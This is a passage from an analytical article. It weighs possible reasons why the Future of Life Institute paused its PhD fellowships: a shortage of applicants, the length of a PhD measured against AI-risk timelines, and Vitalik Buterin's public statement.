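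**A shortage of suitable applicants** would explain why the classes became so small after 2022. The pledge could have made the shortage worse by putting off students who wanted the option of working at an AI company. But there is no good evidence for or against this explanation. FLI hasn't published application numbers since the first round. A reviewer in the second round thought most of the applications were outstanding, but that was in 2022, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

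**The length of a PhD** may have been a factor. A student who applied in autumn 2026 would normally start in 2027 and finish around 2032. If FLI believes AI could become uncontrollable before then, it might prefer to fund experienced researchers or campaigns for regulation. This would fit its reported argument that the situation has changed since 2021.

FLI has not publicly given the length of a PhD as a reason for the pause. If that were the main problem, FLI could have shortened the PhD award or kept the postdoctoral fellowship, since postdocs can begin research immediately. PhD students also do useful research before they graduate. Three members of the first class published their survey of human feedback within about a year of starting their fellowships.

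**Buterin's statement** is the weakest of these explanations. FLI may have posted its notice before 13 March, and a later date would not show that he caused it. He had no power over FLI's decisions, and his reported criticisms were about political campaigns and biosafety, not the fellowships. If FLI had wanted to win back his approval, expanding a research programme would have made more sense than pausing one. FLI's website also still used his name for the fellowships in October.
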